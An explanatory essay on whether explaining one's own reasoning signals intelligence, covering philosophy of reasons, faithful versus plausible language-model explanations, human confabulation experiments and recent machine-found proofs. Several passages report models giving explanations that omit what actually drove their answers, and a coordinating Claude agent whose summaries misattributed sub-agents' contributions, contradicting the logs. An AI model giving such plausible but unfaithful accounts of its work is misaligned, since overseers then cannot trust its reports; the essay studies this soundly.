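# Is the ability to explain one's own reasoning a sign of intelligence?

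## What the claim says and what an explanation can get right

A self-explanation is a person's or language model's account of why they reached an answer or decision. A student gives one when she tells a teacher how she got her result, and a doctor gives one when he tells a patient why he chose one drug over another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce self-explanations whenever a user asks "why?", and often without being asked. Many people take a good self-explanation as a sign of intelligence. Whether they are right depends a great deal on what they mean by "good".

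The belief has practical effects. Examiners give marks for working, and interviewers ask candidates to talk through a past decision. If a fluent explanation is poor evidence of ability, both will sometimes favour someone who explains well over someone who decides well but explains badly. Users of language models face a similar risk. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that explanations in ordinary prose are attractive in fields such as medicine because they give a strong impression of transparency. They also cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

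### Three claims

The statement that explaining one's own reasoning is a sign of intelligence runs together at least three claims:

- Giving good reasons for one's answers is evidence of intelligence.
- Correctly reporting what caused one's answers is evidence of intelligence.
- Failing at either of these is evidence against intelligence.

Someone can accept one of these and doubt another. A debater can argue well for a position assigned to her by coin toss. Her reasons may show skill, but the audience can't learn from them how she came to hold her own views.

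A good self-explanation is evidence of intelligence if an intelligent agent is more likely to give one than an unintelligent agent is. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that gap and on how common good explanations are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 very able people can correctly report what caused their answers, and only 2 in 100 less able people can. A correct report then multiplies the odds that the speaker is very able by 10 (20 divided by 2). A failure multiplies those odds by about 0.82 (80 divided by 98), which reduces them only slightly. So if success is evidence for intelligence, failure must be some evidence against it, but that evidence may be far too weak to act on.

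### What intelligence means here

This report defines intelligence as success over a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. That is close to the definition Legg and Hutter (2007) drew from some 70 others by dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definitions they collected often mention learning, adapting and solving new problems, but never explaining one's own reasoning. Perhaps the closest is the psychologist J. Drever's remark that intelligence at its lowest level requires an animal to be aware, however dimly, of how its behaviour bears on an objective.

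More recent definitions, written with AI in mind, mostly follow the same pattern. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a long tradition of human ability testing. The list includes reasoning about other people's mental states but not reporting one's own reasons.

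*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closest to an exception. It lists metacognition as one of ten faculties of general intelligence, and defines it as what a system knows about its own cognitive processes and how well it can monitor and control them. This includes knowing one's limits and habits, estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors, and judging where a piece of information came from. These skills are related to explaining one's reasoning, but a system could have all of them to a high degree and still misreport why it gave a particular answer. The paper also quotes an early definition of AGI that includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", so the idea that self-knowledge is part of intelligence has some history in the field.

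*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats explaining as an extension of answering. On this account, a system's justifications must meet the same standards of correctness as its answers. This makes giving good reasons part of intelligent performance almost by definition, but it leaves open whether the reasons given were the ones that produced the answer.

The definitions don't settle the matter, because a sign of something need not be part of its definition. Doctors treat a cough as evidence of a lung infection, for example, even though coughing isn't part of what a lung infection is. But the definitions do mean that anyone defending the three claims needs data on whether explaining one's reasoning is correlated with ability.

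### Having a reason and acting for it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson says that having a reason for an action means having a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believing that this action is of that kind. For example, I have a reason to flip the switch if I want the room lit and believe that flipping the switch will light it. But a person can have such a reason and perform the action without acting for that reason.

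Davidson illustrates the gap with a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it, so he has a reason to raise his arm. But having this reason doesn't show that he acted on it, since he might have been waving to a friend. To explain the action, we have to say that he raised his arm because of that reason. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, meaning that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action.

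Philosophers still dispute that last step. Capraru writes in *Why are people often rational?* that most have sided with Davidson, but that several opponents have found ways to account for the "because" without causes. The dispute matters little for this question, because both camps need to distinguish a reason a person merely has from the reason that person acted on.

From here on, a *justification* means reasons that support an answer, whether or not they helped produce it, and a *causal account* means a statement of what actually produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other with the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The tax will also help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. A minister who explains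 the tax only by citing obesity gives a sound justification but a false causal account.

The encyclopedia also notes that something can explain a person's action without being a reason in that person's eyes. Jealousy helps explain why Othello kills Desdemona, but the reason he considers is her supposed infidelity. A correct causal account may therefore have to include something that the person never treated as a reason and may never have noticed.

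Davidson held that people usually know their own reasons without observing themselves or collecting evidence, and find themselves wrong only on "rare occasions". But if reasons are causes, knowing your reasons means knowing what caused your action, and people normally need evidence to know what caused something. Speaks (2004) argues in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson does little to explain how such knowledge is possible. Davidson's claim that mistakes are rare is also a guess, and psychologists have since found that people sometimes leave out what influenced them when they explain themselves.

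### Plausible and faithful explanations

Computer scientists drew a similar distinction when they faced the practical problem of judging the explanations that go with a program's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the two terms that most later work uses. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the decision.

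Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because a judge given no explanation would at least know that the grounds were missing.

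They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the program well enough to judge would not need the explanation. So when researchers ask volunteers to rate explanations, the ratings measure plausibility.

Usefulness is no better as a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a hypothetical system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a program's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. The quality of the explanation is therefore evidence that the answer is good, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program decided. So evidence for the claim about good reasons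 can accumulate without supporting the claim about causes.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, than look for a single counterexample. Plausibility depends on who is listening, so it is not the same as good justification. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning.

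### One refused loan, four explanations

A lender refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but tells the applicant it was because of income. Is this a good explanation? We assume that an income too small to cover the repayments is a good reason to refuse, and that a postcode by itself is a bad one. The cases in the table differ in the actual reason for the decision, the applicant's income and the reason the lender gives.

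| What decided the refusal | Applicant's income | Reason the lender gives | Justification | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Too low for the repayments | Income | Good | True |
| Postcode | Too low for the repayments | Income | Good | False |
| Postcode | Ample | Postcode | Bad | True |
| Postcode | Ample | Income | Bad | False |

A lender might reject an applicant because of their postcode but cite their income, which really is too low. The explanation would pass an audit of the paperwork because the payslips support it, but it hides the fact that the lender makes loans to people on the same income a few streets away. To find that out, someone has to submit the same application with a different postcode and see whether the answer changes, because even a careful reading of the refusal won't reveal it. Researchers call such an altered case a *counterfactual*, and many experiments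 on self-explanation use one in some form.

The lender who openly cites the postcode reports the cause of the decision correctly but has made a bad decision. A person can therefore explain a decision accurately without being good at making such decisions. An observer who saw only this refusal would have little reason to think well of the lender's judgement.

If the stated reason is low income but the applicant earns plenty, the applicant can at least object, because a payslip is enough to show that the reason is false, whatever the real cause was.

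The table does not record whether the lender knows the truth, and the refused applicant receives the same letter either way. A lender who writes "income" when he knows the postcode was the reason is lying. If he sincerely but wrongly believes income was the reason, he is *confabulating*, which means giving a false account of his own reasons without knowing that it is false.

### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

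A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. In each run, the network computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which a reader of the output never sees.

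Suppose a bank gives a model a loan application and asks for a yes or a no. The model outputs "No". An employee types "Why?", and the model continues the text, which now contains the application, the bank's question, the "No" and the "Why?". It may answer "Because the income is too low for the repayments". It produces that sentence the same way it produced the "No", one likely token after another.

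*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) bases its argument on this fact. Generating an explanation is another run of the model, so the paper argues that the explanation can reveal no more about how the model produced the answer than the answer itself can. The paper contrasts this with techniques that derive an explanation from the program's workings.

The bank could also ask the model to reason before it answers. The model might then write that the applicant earns 1,500 a month, that repayments would take 900, that the remainder would not cover rent, and that the answer is therefore no. Reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is called a *chain of thought*. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer from text that includes every token of the chain.

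*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studied explanations written before and after a prediction. It reports that an earlier team, which trained models to explain in either order, saw accuracy drop slightly. But for ChatGPT and later models, writing out the reasoning first often improves the answer, especially on complex problems such as mathematics. The written reasoning therefore contributes to the answer, but this doesn't show that each step played the part it appears to play, and models sometimes omit a cue that influenced them. The same is true of reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out, they generate text by the same token-by-token loop as other language models.

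Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such a request can affect how accurately a model predicts. The bank's model might therefore decide the same application on different grounds when it answers in a single word than when it reasons first, and an explanation of one decision would not apply to the other.

Answers and explanations come out of the same process, but that doesn't guarantee that they agree. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the features of the input that influence a model's answer may differ from those that influence its explanation, so that different reasoning lies behind each. For example, the postcode could drive the "No" while the income figure drives the sentence about income.

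But the argument from a shared process does not show that a model must get its own causes wrong. Most current language models are transformers, which can use intermediate results from earlier tokens when computing a new one. Some trace of what led to the "No" may therefore be available when the model writes its explanation, though only experiments can show whether the model uses it. A correct causal account also does not have to list activations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* suggests that neither people nor models have a transparent view of their own mechanism, and that both explain themselves in terms of the subject matter. "It was the postcode" is such an explanation, and it can be right or wrong about the cause.

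Training strongly pushes models towards sounding right. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) traces this to two stages. Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of human writing, which teaches it to answer as a person would. They then train it further on human ratings, and the raters reward responses that seem coherent to them. A rater who reads "the income is too low" can check it against the application, but can't see whether the model based its decision on income. The more this training makes all models fluent, regardless of ability, the less a user can infer about a model's ability from a fluent explanation.

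## The arguments for and against treating explanation as a sign of intelligence

The belief that wise people can explain what they do goes back at least to ancient Greece. In Plato's *Apology* (translated 1914), Socrates tells the jury at his trial how he came to test other people's wisdom. The oracle at Delphi had said that no one was wiser than he was. Socrates thought that he knew very little, so he went looking for someone wiser to prove the oracle wrong. After trying politicians, he went to the poets, chose the poems that seemed most carefully made, and asked what they meant. He says almost any bystander could have talked about the poems better than the poets did. He decided that poets write by natural gift and inspiration, as prophets speak, and not by wisdom.

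Socrates accepts that poets and prophets say many fine things, and denies only that they understand them. So his story includes people who do something well without being able to explain it, and bystanders who can explain it but perhaps couldn't have done it. If intelligence means succeeding at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, a fine poem is some evidence of intelligence whether or not the poet can discuss it. Socrates also agrees that the craftsmen knew many things he didn't, but he doesn't say that he found this out by asking them to explain their work.

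Plato sets a stricter standard in the *Gorgias* (translated 1925). Socrates refuses to call cookery an art, meaning a skilled craft, because cooks can't explain the nature of what they use and so can't say why any of it works. He later contrasts them with doctors, who have studied the patient's nature and the reasons for their treatments, while cooks rely on routine and on remembering what usually happens. Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, concedes that cooks might well be indignant and that the position looks highly implausible on its face. It is easier to accept for unusual cases, because a doctor who knows why a treatment works can often adapt it when it stops working, while a cook who only remembers what usually works has no basis for deciding what to change.

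The justification Socrates wants from a doctor is about bodies and treatments. She could give it in full without revealing what caused her to choose this treatment for this patient.

### Oral examinations and machines that teach

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, applied a similar test to machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replied to Professor Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing pointed out that examiners already use an oral examination, or *viva voce*, to find out whether someone understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

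Turing imagines an examiner questioning a machine about the first line of its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance", which Turing takes to cover tricks such as playing a recording.

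The follow-up questions are the main test here, because a candidate could memorise a defence of the line but could hardly have prepared for a question about Mr Pickwick. Even so, none of the machine's answers describes how it wrote the sonnet. The line is the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, so a machine could have copied it and still given all the same answers, which would be equally good reasons for preferring summer to spring.

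Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, wanted machines to do more than satisfy an examiner. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, restates them. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied the same data on their own.

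Muggleton and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a machine's explanation helps people. A machine passes their test if a group of people is more accurate on new cases, on average, after a brief look at the rule the machine learned from a set of examples than after a brief look at the examples themselves. They tested a program called Metagol on a concept that depends on how things are related to one another, as "grandparent" does. People could not learn the concept from examples alone, but they could apply Metagol's definition correctly.

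Michie's test is harder to pass by sounding good, because a learner who only feels they have understood will still get the new cases wrong. But it still tests what the machine can teach about the subject. People taught by Metagol learned a rule for sorting cases, but nothing about how the program had searched for it.

### Why explaining might take intelligence

To explain something well, a speaker has to know the subject and have some idea of what the listener knows and can take in. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) gave people rules that a machine had learned for simple two-player games. People played significantly better than those who taught themselves when the rules fell within a "cognitive window", roughly the range that a person can absorb and use, but significantly worse than those who had no help when the rules fell outside it.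 A machine can therefore learn a useful theory and still make people play worse by explaining it in a form they can't use.

Language models write far more readable prose than those rules, but their explanations may still fail to teach. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants learned by themselves, with explanations from a system built on a language model, or with short explanations by a human expert. The language model's explanations were not enough to teach the strategy, and there was a systematic gap between measures of their quality and what people learned. This supports Michie's decision to test the pupil, and it suggests that much of what people admire in an explanation doesn't make it better at teaching.

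Explaining also lets other people correct the explainer. Muggleton and colleagues recall a debate from the early 1980s about MYCIN, a medical program that stored expert knowledge as if-then rules. The computer scientist William Clancey doubted that a flat list of rules was enough for people other than the original author to modify them, justify them or teach from them. A colleague can't repair a rule without knowing what it was for. Someone who explains their reasoning therefore gets more chances to improve it, which should make them better at the task. If so, explaining is partly a cause of ability as well as a sign of it.

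In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) makes a distinction similar to Plato's between medicine and cookery. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. King calls such systems impressive, but points out that a predictive model need not form explanatory hypotheses, design decisive experiments or revise its own concepts. He reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that combine work of this kind. But AlphaFold 2 still does something that took human specialists great effort, and asking it for an explanation would not have revealed that ability.

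### Skill without theory

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that the whole tradition had the relation between doing and explaining backwards. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that to act intelligently is first to consider the right rule or fact and then to act on it. His argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first thinks, intelligently, about how to do it.
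2. Thinking about how to do something is itself an action, which a person can do well or stupidly, for example by picking a rule that doesn't apply.
3. By the supposition, this thinking is intelligent only if some earlier thinking guided it, and that thinking needs more thinking before it, without end.
4. So nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

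Ryle thought that people usually learn to do a thing well first and work out the theory later, if at all. His examples include the wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but can't give a recipe for either. He also observed that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that Ryle assumes too much about what it takes to use knowledge. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob uses the knowledge that knobs open doors without considering it. If knowledge can guide action without a separate act of thinking, the regress never starts. But this reply gives little support to the claim that explaining is a sign of intelligence, because people may struggle to put into words the knowledge they use without considering it.

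The regress removes one reason to expect that intelligent people can explain themselves afterwards, namely that they have just gone through the theory in their heads and only need to say it aloud. It leaves open whether they can in fact explain themselves.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, went further and argued that some knowledge can't be fully put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi noted that police could draw out some of this knowledge by showing a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features, but the witness still can't say how they recognise the right ones. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling. For a given angle of imbalance,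 the sharpness of the turn they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and telling it to beginners would not enable them to balance.

Turing, too, accepted that people often reason without knowing it. He described a burnt child who avoids fire as applying scientific induction, and thought people mostly do this unconsciously. He also distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man squeaks if someone pinches him. People can be conscious of the rules they act on, but they learn the laws of their behaviour only by scientific observation, and a full causal account of a decision might need some of those laws.

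Defenders of the link between explaining and intelligence can object that riding a bicycle and recognising a face are special cases, since few people would call someone unintelligent for failing to explain how they balance. Diagnosis is harder to set aside because it looks much more like reasoning. *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), by Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, compared two sets of rules for identifying soybean diseases. One set came from questioning an expert in plant disease, and a program worked out the other from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new plants, the expert's rules ranked the right disease first about 72% of the time, compared with more than 97% for the program's rules. The expert knew the diseases well, but the rules he could state captured only part of what it takes to tell them apart.

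### Reasons made for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reach most of their conclusions by intuition, without knowing how. In their view, the ability to produce reasons evolved mainly to help people justify themselves to others and persuade them, rather than to guide decisions.

Their theory predicts that people will be poor at criticizing their own reasons and good at criticizing other people's. A speaker who wants to win agreement has little to gain from looking for objections, and can wait for the listener to raise them. The listener has to be more careful, to avoid being misled. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments with the Wason selection task. In this puzzle, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to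 check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998) that only 9% of students working alone got such a puzzle right, compared with about three-quarters of small groups that discussed it.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a good explanation is mainly a sign of social and argumentative skill. The speaker has worked out what this listener will accept, found reasons for a position already taken, and perhaps answered an objection in advance. This is a real and often useful kind of intelligence, but someone who has it can defend a bad decision almost as well as a good one. The group results in the card experiment suggest that reasons become more informative when someone argues back, as Turing's examiner does to get his evidence.

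Confabulation also looks less strange on this view, because a person who sincerely gives an acceptable reason that played no part in the decision is using the faculty in much the normal way. Mercier and Sperber think that people who give reasons commit themselves to acting consistently with them, so the reason may still matter afterwards. For instance, a lender who says he refused a loan because of the applicant's low income invites complaints if he then lends to someone who earns the same.

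Not everyone accepts Mercier and Sperber's claim that explicit reasoning evolved for persuasion. People also reason explicitly in private, to plan a journey or check a calculation, and Mercier and Sperber have to treat this as a secondary use. But even if reasoning did evolve for persuasion, it could still work better in more intelligent people, just as their vocabularies might be larger. Researchers would have to measure whether it does, because evolutionary theory can't settle the question.

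### How far a good explanation should change your mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, makes it possible to see where each of these arguments bears on the inference. Let I stand for "this agent is intelligent" and E for "this agent gave a good explanation". Then:

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / [P(E | I) × P(I) + P(E | not I) × P(not I)]

P(I) is how probable it seemed before the explanation that the agent was intelligent, and P(I | E) is how probable it should seem afterwards. P(E | I) is the chance that an intelligent agent would give a good explanation, and P(E | not I) is the chance that an unintelligent one would.

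The table starts from even odds, so P(I) is 50% in every row. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Chance of a good explanation if intelligent | Chance if not intelligent | Probability of intelligence after a good explanation | Probability after a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

In the top row, few unintelligent agents can give a good explanation, so hearing one raises the probability that an agent is intelligent from 50% to 90%. In the middle row, intelligent agents explain themselves well just as often, but 60% of unintelligent agents can too, so a good explanation raises the probability only to 60%. When most agents can give a good explanation, a poor one is more informative, and here it lowers the probability by 30 points.

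Ryle's and Polanyi's arguments belong in the bottom row. They suggest that many capable agents can't explain what they do, which makes an intelligent agent less likely to give a good explanation. In that row, a good explanation is still strong evidence of intelligence, but a poor one is very weak evidence against it, so Socrates was too quick to judge the poets.

The starting probability also matters. If one agent in ten is intelligent, a good explanation raises the probability that the agent giving it is intelligent to 50% with the likelihoods in the top row, and to 14% with those in the middle row.

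Language models probably belong closer to the middle row than people do, because they are trained on human writing. A model can learn from textbooks and worked solutions what a good explanation looks like, including small admissions of doubt, even for problems it can't solve. Students do this too when they memorise sample answers, but they have read far fewer examples. This would make an unintelligent agent more likely to explain well, so a good explanation would be weaker evidence of intelligence.

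Training models on explanations might not make explanation a much weaker sign of intelligence, because it may also teach them to solve the problems. Some models that were fluent but incapable would then become capable. The strength of the sign depends on how well the models that remain incapable can explain themselves, and a general rise in fluency doesn't show how well they can.

An examiner can recover some of the lost evidence by asking more questions. In the middle row, each good answer multiplies the odds of intelligence by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). Five good answers multiply them by about 7.6, which raises a probability of 50% to 88%. This assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that an unintelligent agent who answers one question well is no more likely to answer the next one well. The assumption fails if the agent has memorised answers, which may cover all five questions.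 Turing's examiner therefore needed a question as odd as the one about Mr Pickwick.

Even a correct causal account of one's own reasoning may not be a sign of intelligence, because some very simple systems can give one. Michie described how an expert system, a program that applies a list of if-then rules, could explain an action by displaying the sequence of rules that had produced it, which he said was done "somewhat trivially but quite effectively". The display is entirely accurate, but a program with ten rules can produce it as easily as one with ten thousand. An accurate report of one's own workings can therefore be evidence of intelligence only if those workings are complicated enough to be difficult to report.

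### A proof found by a machine

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is about linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. An operator is bounded if it can't stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space that matters most in mathematical physics, maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. The paper constructs a bounded operator that doesn't.

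Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) outlines the proof, which builds the operator as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and joins copies of the same block with small perturbations. The proof then assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three proof checkers. Passing a checker doesn't guarantee that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so the auditors also expanded the statement into its basic definitions and confirmed that it was about Hilbert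 spaces.

The proof is a complete justification of the theorem. No fact about how the model found the proof could make the theorem more or less certain. But a reader who follows every line still can't tell how the model found it. The same five pages could have come from one lucky idea or from weeks of failed attempts. The proof's assumption that an invariant subspace exists doesn't mean that the model ever expected to find one.

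The order of a proof need not be the order of its discovery. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, a Russian news report, describes the search as if it began with finite-dimensional spaces, added blocks one after another and then moved on to infinitely many dimensions. The proof builds the operator in the same order. The search may have gone that way too, but the proof is not evidence that it did.

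Outsiders know about the search only from a few remarks alongside the proof. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that on 5 November, while working on the proof, an internal research model read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier problem, and that it found the proof on 14 November. The proof would be just as valid if those remarks were false. An honest account of the search wouldn't fix a flawed proof either. In January 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer, but within days a gap came to light that they couldn't close, and they withdrew the paper.

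Finding a proof also doesn't guarantee being able to explain it well to people. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a separate step-by-step guide to the operator for human readers. In another case from 2026, a researcher at Anthropic announced a solution to a well-known problem in the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written". Anyone who judged the work only by its exposition would have badly underrated it.

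In another case, Anthropic more explicitly separated the justification for a result from the history of its discovery. In August 2026, a Claude model proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic published a paper on the result, a formal proof, an account of the discovery and transcripts of the work as separate documents.

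Anthropic's account of the discovery, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, includes a warning that it does not verify any mathematics. Claude compiled it from the logs of about sixty sub-agents, separate copies of the model that worked under a coordinating copy. The coordinator's own summaries contradict the logs in two places. The coordinator credited one repair to sub-agent D, but sub-agent A had proposed it and D had made it rigorous. It also credited a simplification to a referee, but another sub-agent had written it a quarter of an hour before the referee first read it. Both errors concern how the argument was found and do not affect the theorem.

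The logs are also incomplete. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a transcript of one sub-agent's work, lacks the text of the model's thinking. The coordinator had also read a list of old ideas at the start, and several resembled the change of approach that later led to the first result. According to Anthropic's account, the logs can't show whether the list prompted that change.

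## Experiments on people whose choices had a hidden cause

Most explanations people give for their own decisions are hard to check, because there is rarely an independent record of what caused the decision. Psychologists get around this by varying a factor that affects people's choices, asking them to explain those choices, and checking whether they mention the factor. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups and treat the groups alike in every other way, a reliable difference between the groups' choices must come from that factor, whatever people say about their reasons. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

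### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In a similar study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right.

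Some people would have picked the right-most pair anyway, so the results don't show whose choices were affected by position. But position must have influenced many of the participants, and none of them said so. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish.

A more serious objection is that position may not have been the immediate cause of anyone's choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been "shopping around", passing over the pairs they saw first in favour of later ones. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks developed this idea in "Unconscious Influences on Decision Making" (2014). Suppose a shopper works from left to right and prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. She will often end up with the right-most pair, but she chose it by comparing the pairs, and position mattered only because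 it determined which pair she saw last. She would therefore not be quite wrong to deny that position influenced her.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics about introspection wrongly expect people to know what caused their decision process, when introspection, if it works, should reveal only the process itself. On this view, a shopper who says she chose the last pair because it felt softer may be correctly reporting how she decided, even if she has no idea why it felt softer.

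On this objection, some of the answers are true but incomplete. A lender might sincerely find an applicant's income too low because her postcode influenced how he read the payslips. "The income looked too low" would be a true report of what he thought, but it would not tell the applicant why he refused her and accepted someone with the same income. Whether a causal account is good enough depends on how far back in the chain of causes the listener needs it to go.

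### Detergents, cords and a drowned child

Other studies in the same paper don't depend on the order in which people looked at things. In one, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should have been more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

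These reasons may be partly true. Since 10% of students gave the target answers without any prompting, about half of those who gave them after learning the pairs would probably have done so anyway. For the other half, both the word pair and a mother's box of Tide may have been needed. Nisbett and Wilson concede that in several of their studies, what they manipulated may have been necessary for the response but not sufficient.

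When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for another. So even the students who accepted the right explanation seem to have been guessing which words it applied to.

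In an older experiment, published in 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and one of them, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

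Ericsson and Simon (1980) point out in *Verbal Reports as Data* that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, a detail that people who cite this experiment often leave out. Those who didn't report it described the solution as arriving all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember. This explains the omissions well, but not another of Maier's results. He showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

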